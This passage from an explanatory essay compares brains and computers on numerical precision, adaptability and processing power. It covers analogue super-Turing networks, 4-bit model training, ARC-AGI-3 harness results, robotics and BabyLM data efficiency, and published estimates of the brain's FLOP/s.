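If all the constants are fractions, the network can compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer with unlimited memory. If the constants can be any real numbers, including ones whose infinitely many digits follow no rule, the network can compute more. The laboratory's own summary, UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, says that such a network can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

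The extra ability comes from those digits. For example, a weight's fifth binary digit could be 1 if program number 5 eventually finishes and 0 if it runs for ever, with a digit like this for every possible program. The network can read the digits by repeatedly doubling the number, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to put the answers there. Reading the nth digit requires a precision of about 1 part in 2ⁿ, so a neuron with Luo's precision of 1 in 100 could read six digits.

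In reply to the first worry, Siegelmann argues that physical constants have their effects whether or not anyone knows them. The exact strength of gravity affects how planets move, though physicists have measured it to only a few digits. But other disturbances also act on the planets, and they have a much larger effect than the later digits. Siegelmann acknowledges that the model assumes a world without noise. She also notes that q bits per number are enough to simulate the network for q steps, so a digital computer could reproduce a million steps by storing each number in a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

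Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces an analogue neural network to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Such a machine can tell whether a message contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether every opening bracket has a partner in messages of any length, because that requires a count that can grow without limit. The proof assumes only that the noise is reasonably smooth. It also covers networks of spiking neurons, and the result holds even if the network has unlimited time.

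In 1999, Wolfgang Maass and Eduardo Sontag showed that some common kinds of noise weaken analogue networks further, so that they can't do everything a finite automaton can. These results don't imply that computers are more powerful than brains. A real computer also has limited memory, which makes it a finite automaton, and Maass and Orponen treat digital computation with noise as a special case of their model.

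Siegelmann has also proposed a version that doesn't need precise weights. It adds a coin that comes up heads with probability p, where p can be any real number, and in theory this still lets the network compute more than a Turing machine can. But the network can learn about p only by counting heads. Estimating the first 20 binary digits would take hundreds of billions of tosses, and p would have to stay constant throughout. Synapses also work by chance, which makes the idea sound closer to biology, but a synapse's release probability changes with its recent activity.

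### Neural networks with 4-bit numbers

Von Neumann knew of no computer that could work reliably with two or three decimal places. AI models now do most of their arithmetic with fewer than that. Training in 8-bit numbers is common, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support a 4-bit format called NVFP4. Its only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that adjusts these values to the block's range.

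If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02. The format can then represent 0.04 and 0.06 but nothing between them, so ordinary rounding turns 0.045 into 0.04. If training always rounded such numbers down, the errors could build up over trillions of tokens. Nvidia's method therefore rounds at random when it calculates how to change the weights. It turns 0.045 into 0.06 a quarter of the time and into 0.04 the rest of the time, so the average is still 0.045. The method deliberately adds noise and relies on many repetitions to cancel it, much as the brain averages over unreliable neurons.

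In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in 8-bit arithmetic and once mostly in 4-bit.

| Tests | 8-bit training | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Several languages | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |

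With 4-bit training, performance was clearly worse only on code, and Nvidia suspects that noisy tests may explain this. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end.

The 4-bit version still used higher precision in places. Nvidia kept about 16% of the main layers in 16 bits and a master copy of all the weights in 32 bits, and ran the tests in 16 bits. The master copy matters because each training step changes a weight only slightly, and rounding to 4 bits would usually erase the change.

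Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested how much of this extra precision is necessary. When they kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, an 8-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens ended with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a model trained in 16 bits. For a 30-billion-weight model, the gap was under 0.81%. But when they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Short experiments can miss such failures, and the ranking of the methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens. Most of these researchers work for Nvidia, which sells the chips, but they reported the failure clearly.

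Reinforcement learning also tolerates low precision. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a model that trained in 4 bits and generated its practice answers in 8 bits came within 2% of one that used 16 bits throughout.

Running a trained model takes less precision than training it, because nobody has to add tiny changes to its weights. The language model on IBM's NorthPole chips did as well with 4-bit weights as the original. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format. Microsoft researchers went lower the same year with BitNet b1.58, a 2-billion-weight model whose main weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so each holds at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. Its developers report that it performed about as well as ordinary models of its size. Nobody has published a comparable result for a model as large as the leading ones.

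High precision therefore doesn't separate machines from brains. If it gave machines their abilities or made them rigid, cutting 16 bits to 4 should change what they can do far more than it does. The remaining difference is in learning. Machines still train with a 32-bit copy of each weight, while Bartol and colleagues could distinguish only about 26 sizes of synapse, or 4.7 bits. Either synapses store finer information in their chemistry, which measuring their size would miss, or brains learn in a way that doesn't need it.

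The brain's low precision makes the forecast dates for human-level machines slightly earlier. A machine that has to match signals of five to seven bits can use 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips do two to six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. At the doubling rates Bostrom used, that speedup equals one to four years of hardware progress.

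## Precision against flexibility: what tests of adaptability show

Critics of the comparison also use "precision" in a looser sense. They say a computer is exact at fully defined tasks but fails when the task changes, while people adapt. Many of AI's famous successes, such as chess, were at tasks of this kind, so these critics think they make machines seem closer to human ability than they are.

A pocket calculator fits this description. It is harder to say whether current AI models do. Researchers have built tests that measure how much a person or machine needs to see before it can do something new.

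### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the argument, starting with a 1965 report that compared AI to alchemy. Programs of that time followed explicit rules, and Dreyfus argued that experts mostly don't. A learner may change gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver does it by feel and often can't say at what speed. Rules also have exceptions, so a program needs more rules for when each one applies, and those have exceptions too. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because having bodies, needs and experience of the world lets them see what matters in a situation.

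Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tested the idea by having the chess master Julio Kaplan play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of one per second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker player. The brothers concluded that strong players see good moves without working them out. But a demonstration with one player is weak evidence, and it doesn't show what Kaplan's brain was doing unconsciously.

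Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules. But a neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write the skill down as rules. Dreyfus later accepted that networks avoid part of his objection, but he doubted that networks without human needs and a human body would generalise as people do.

He also suggested that a brain may not need to calculate at all, just as planets stay in orbit without solving equations. Topper (2023), in *Is the Human Brain a Computer?*, replies that physical processes don't solve hard problems effortlessly. A soap film tends towards the smallest possible surface, but when the problem is hard enough it settles into a shape that isn't the smallest. Topper adds that the only physical processes known to be exponentially harder to simulate on a digital computer are certain quantum ones, and that there is no convincing evidence that the brain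 relies on them. A machine could therefore reproduce a skill that nobody can state as rules.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could play checkers like an adult but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but very little time to improve abstract thought. How hard people find a task, such as seeing or playing chess, is a poor guide to how much computing it requires.

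In 1998, Moravec described human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. He also thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

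This supports the critics on one point. A machine can beat the best human at chess because people are badly suited to it, and may still be far behind them at everything else. But Moravec expected machines to match even people's strongest abilities within another half century, by about 2048.

### Robots

Driving takes both perception and movement, and machines now do it commercially. By September 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, and its cars operate only in areas it has prepared for.

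Housework has been harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by a group at Stanford University, teams had to make a simulated robot do 50 household chores. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, about 1,200 hours in total, of people steering the robot. The winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. The robot was simulated, so worn motors and weak grippers can't explain the low score.

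Robots do much better on jobs they have practised. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π*0.6 had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The model learned from demonstrations and then from its own attempts, and people corrected some of its mistakes. On some of the hardest jobs, this practice more than doubled the amount of work the robot finished and roughly halved its failures.

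At the end of 2025, robots could do some chores well after training for them, while a person can do most chores in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robotics is improving quickly, and newer systems may well do better.

### How many words a child needs

People also seem to need far fewer examples than machines do. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to research cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That adds up to 20 to 70 million words by age ten. The 12-billion-weight model in Nvidia's 4-bit experiment trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words, at least 100,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

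Evolution can't have supplied the missing text. By Moravec's figure, the human genome holds only a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte. It could contain a very good method of learning, but not trillions of words.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Its main tracks allow fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. The organisers want to encourage efficient training methods and make experiments on models more relevant to human learning, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces an additional track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 edition.

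Many of the tests concern grammar. For example, a model passes if it gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first competition outperformed Meta's Llama 2 on the challenge's tests. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens.

The comparison with children is loose. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first competition was of a kind that children plausibly encounter. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that models are also allowed to use any amount of computing and to read the text ten times. A model in the larger track can therefore process up to a billion words.

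Much of the progress has come from better training methods. One common method hides words in the text and trains the model to fill them in. The system that won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025 changed which words it hid as training went on.

BabyLM suggests that models don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. That finding doesn't extend to knowledge and reasoning. Models trained on much less text are far less capable than a ten-year-old in conversation, so human learning is still much more efficient.

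Since companies can copy a trained model, this matters mainly when a task is new and has no training data. The model then has to learn from the information it receives during the task.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

François Chollet, then a Google engineer, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle in the 2019 version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting.

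ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which runs the tests, had more than 400 untrained people try the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

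ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting. The games contain no words or numbers and are designed not to resemble existing ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private so that developers can't train on them.

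Finishing a game isn't enough for a high score, because the test also counts moves. For each level, the score is

score = (moves a person needs ÷ moves the machine needs)²

up to a cap. If a person needs 10 moves and the machine needs 20, the machine gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves is free, so the score measures how much experience a player needs, not how much computing it uses.

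The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

Machine scores have risen very quickly:

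| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% |

In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported that the best models did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 than on the original test. Within six months, this no longer described the results on either of the newer tests well.

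The foundation attributes the progress on the first two tests mainly to models that reason at length before they answer. Models that answer immediately still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This fits the earlier results on chain of thought.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model can remember.

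A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model runs again for each one. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, passes on the model's written notes but not the private reasoning behind them. Suppose Astra infers at move 40 that yellow tiles reverse the controls. If its notes leave this out, it has to infer it again.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own products. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older material when the conversation gets too long. Astra's scores depended on the harness and on how much reasoning it was set to do:

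| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. The lowest score was 34 points above the best Standard score. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

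OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet holds that a harness must not contain knowledge of the test, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. By that standard, 99.9% is a legitimate result. It is also the better figure for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

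The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a large improvement in two months.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation acknowledges that it was wrong to expect efficiency with moves to keep distinguishing people from AI.

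Astra cost roughly 19 times as much per game as a human tester, though. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed.

### Learning to learn, or training for the test

In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls Astra a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. Critics reply that the games may no longer be new in the relevant sense, because a developer who can't see the private games can still generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them.

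*ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this had already happened with the two earlier tests. The test software gives colours as numbers, without a key. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC puzzles. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material.

The paper also describes a harness that researchers wrote for Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game. The strategies people had built into it didn't carry over to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

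The best independent evidence on Opus 5 comes from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

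Opus 5's results therefore probably reflect both better general reasoning and practice with this type of game. Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to it. But practice alone can't explain Astra's results, because the model still had to work out the rules of each private game, and did so in fewer moves than people.

People, like AI models, reason best about things they know, so *ARC-AGI-3* overstates human flexibility when it claims that AI reasoning is tied to what a model knows and human reasoning is not. Chess masters, for example, can remember a position from a real game after looking at it for a few seconds, but they do little better than beginners if the pieces are placed at random. People and AI models differ in how much experience they need before they can start reasoning about a subject.

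ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is human-level. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much ordinary work has neither.

### Half the time and nearly always

A model that can do a task may not succeed every time. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. Its headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but it also calculates the length for an 80% success rate.

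Late in 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did so on tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% reliability, the task lengths fell to 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was therefore far ahead on the headline 50% measure but slightly behind at 80%, which an employer would care more about. Developers have since replaced both models with better ones, so the exact lengths are out of date.

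Reliability matters more as a job gets longer. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and any error ruins the result, the whole job succeeds only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. To finish 95% of such jobs, the model would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them and go back. A model that checks its own work can do the same, and this may help more than making each step more accurate.

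A model with a 50% success rate might fail at random on half its attempts at every task, or it might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the others. Random failures are fairly easy to fix if someone can check the results, since five independent attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. Repeated attempts don't help with tasks the model can't do at all. The uneven results on Witness are more like the second case, so they support the critics more than random errors would.

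### Is the gap in the hardware?

Nobody has traced any of these shortfalls to the differences between computer hardware and the brain, and the clearest improvements did not require brain-like chips. Astra gained 37 points because software let it keep its reasoning. Physical Intelligence halved its robot's failures by giving it more practice, and BabyLM teams improved their models with new training methods.

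These results don't prove that hardware is irrelevant, because nobody compared different kinds of hardware. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a model's score and the number of operations used to train it, even though every team in a track had the same limit on data. More computing power may therefore help a model learn more from the same amount of text.

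A rough calculation suggests this could explain part of the child's advantage. A child who hears 7 million words a year and is awake for 12 hours a day hears a word about every 2.3 waking seconds. In that time, the synapses of an adult-sized brain receive between 2 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ spikes. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or about 10¹¹ per word for Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model. If one spike at one synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs at least 200 times as many operations per word. Most of those operations have nothing to do with language, so the true ratio could be much smaller. But if this explanation is right, the child's efficiency is a reason to give machines more computing per word, which ordinary chips can provide.

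Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, suggests a different role for hardware. He divides an intelligence's computing power by the rate at which it can communicate, and gets about 10¹⁶ for a person and 10 for a desktop computer. He argues that because people can share so little of what they think, each has to build their own detailed model of the world and of other people. That might help explain why people can understand a new situation from a few clues, but this is speculation, and the figure for people depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

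Lack of a body is a more common explanation, and it was part of Dreyfus's argument. Astra has no body, yet it learned unfamiliar games that depend on objects, movement and simple physics, so a body isn't necessary for that kind of adaptability. Pictures haven't made up for the missing experience so far either. In the second BabyLM Challenge, no system trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. But captioned pictures are a poor substitute for handling things, so this is weak evidence about what a robot could learn.

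For now, the shortage of data is enough to explain why robots struggle with physical work. The BEHAVIOR teams had 1,200 hours of demonstrations, while a four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had more than 17,000 hours of looking, reaching and moving around. Developers can't download this experience from the internet as they can download text for language models. They have to collect it with real machines or produce it in simulations that are accurate enough. If robots still failed at ordinary chores after a comparable amount of varied practice, the case for a deeper difference would be much stronger.

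## Estimating the brain's processing power

The comparison between a child and a language model counted one spike at one synapse as one operation. Any other way of converting the brain's activity into operations per second also depends on an assumption. Published estimates run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's biology a machine would have to copy.

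### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec didn't try to work out what each neuron computes. He started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. The retina has about a million output fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. Moravec took it to process ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

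1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain allows only 1,000 per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed spikes in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that imitate the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons, with a million instructions per second for each group.

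He checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. If Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the two players should have been about equal, and they nearly were.

This check is weak because nobody has measured what fraction of his brain's processing power Kasparov could apply to chess. If the brain did 10¹⁷ operations per second, the same match would imply a fraction of about 1 in 30,000, and nothing we know about chess excludes that. The power a machine needs also depends on its program. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kasparov's successor as world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining about 8 million positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

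The retina calculation also has problems. Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash didn't appear, and suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Carlsmith also estimates how much computing is needed by neural networks that predict the retina's output. For a million output fibres, a network trained on salamander cells would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s and one trained on primate cells about 10¹⁴, which are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

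These estimates are probably too high as a measure of what seeing requires. The networks predict the spikes of individual cells, which a robot doesn't need to do to find its way around a room, and nobody has shown that the networks do this efficiently. Carlsmith also had to extrapolate from small black-and-white images and a handful of cells.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ, with Moravec having given 0.02 grams and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar 0.4 grams. Depending on the scaling used, Moravec's figure for the retina gives anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the newer networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

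The retina may not be typical of the brain either. It changes less with experience and has fewer connections that loop back. In reply to a similar objection, Moravec suggested that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important. In that case, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's processing power.

### Multiplying synapses by spikes

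Most estimates skip the retina and count signals across the whole brain. Bostrom got his upper figure this way:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 spikes per second × 5 bits per spike ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷

which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* starts from 10¹⁴ connections and lets each of them act every five milliseconds, for about 10¹⁶ signals per second. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises what he did with this number. A full emulation would need about 1,000 calculations per signal, or 10¹⁹ per second. But Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to do what all the brain's regions do, because models of whole regions need much less computing than a count of their parts suggests.

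He had some evidence for this. Simulating a piece of the cerebellum with 10,000 neurons took about 10⁸ calculations per second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. He estimated 10¹⁴ from a model of how people locate sounds.

Both Bostrom and Kurzweil assumed firing rates that the brain can't sustain. In 2003, Peter Lennie used the energy available to the cortex to calculate that its neurons spike only 0.16 times per second on average. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. At one spike per second, Bostrom's figure falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's count of signals to 10¹⁴.

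*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) has the same weakness. It estimates the human brain's processing power at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time a neuron fires, with all 86 billion neurons firing at the highest rate physically possible, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. With Carlsmith's average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, the same method gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The paper also gives a figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸, more than three times the top of its range.

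### Copying the brain in finer detail

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked a different question in their *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008). An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, and they estimated what this would cost at different levels of detail. According to Carlsmith, their figures were:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
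| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These numbers are rough. Carlsmith notes that Sandberg and Bostrom's own inputs seem to give 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, for spiking neurons. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people thought the necessary level lay between spiking neurons and metabolism, but the attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

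*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated the hardware needed to simulate a whole human brain using either a very simple model of each neuron or a moderately detailed one that divides the cell into five parts. It found that either would take a large cluster, but not more than Colossus, which the company xAI built from 100,000 H100 chips. In theory, Colossus can do about 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In 2024, another group used 14,000 graphics processors for a simplified model the size of a human brain.

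Neither of their models includes lasting changes to synapses, so the emulated brain couldn't form new memories. They also warn that a fully realistic biological model might need hundreds of parts per neuron. They call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

A faithful copy of someone's brain would have to preserve details that don't affect how well a machine writes code or reviews a paper. The higher rows of the table have little bearing on human-level AI unless the extra detail turns out to matter for such tasks.

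### Carlsmith's count of mechanisms

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He modelled the brain's mechanisms, scaled up from a part of the brain whose function machines can already reproduce, looked for physical limits set by the brain's energy supply, and compared the brain's internal communication with a computer's. He puts most weight on the first method.

His basic calculation multiplies three quantities:

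| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The low value of one FLOP comes from a model in which each spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes a single addition. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested this model to Carlsmith. A real synapse is more complicated, because its effect on the voltage rises and fades over some milliseconds. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for this, and Carlsmith's high value of 100 allows for other complications.

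A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, depending on how closely the model follows the cell's electrical behaviour. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expects many computational neuroscientists to think the high end includes more detail than necessary, though some research suggests that a single neuron computes far more than the high end allows.

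For learning, he allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike. When an artificial network learns by back-propagation, the learning step takes about as much computation as running the network, and some of the experts he consulted expected a similar ratio in the brain. Many lasting changes in the brain are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But the allowance for learning is one of the least certain parts of the estimate, since nobody knows how brains learn and no artificial system learns in quite the same way.

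Adding the three parts would give about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith ignores the factor of three because his inputs are too rough for it to be meaningful. He concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10%.

These odds are Carlsmith's personal judgement. His background is in philosophy, and he says the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

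### Vision, energy and communication

For the second method, Carlsmith used image recognition as well as the retina. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOPs to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, the network would have to be 100 times larger to match people fully, which raises the requirement to 10¹² FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task would then use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

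Other assumptions give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, and Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". The researcher Eric Drexler reached a similar figure in 2019. He compared systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough.

The energy method starts from Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who estimated human memory). Erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

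minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 degrees, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. The brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) converts this into a limit on FLOP/s. An ideal computer that erased one bit per FLOP could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's energy. The limit is about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit arithmetic and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with multipliers designed like today's.

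This isn't a strict ceiling for the brain, because the principle applies only to erasing information. In theory, a system can carry out very long computations while erasing almost nothing, and a digital machine might then need more FLOPs to imitate it than the limit allows. But there is no sign that the brain works near the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy per bit. On that basis, 20 watts would support roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second. Bits and FLOPs measure different things, but the result is close to Carlsmith's range and depends on different measurements.

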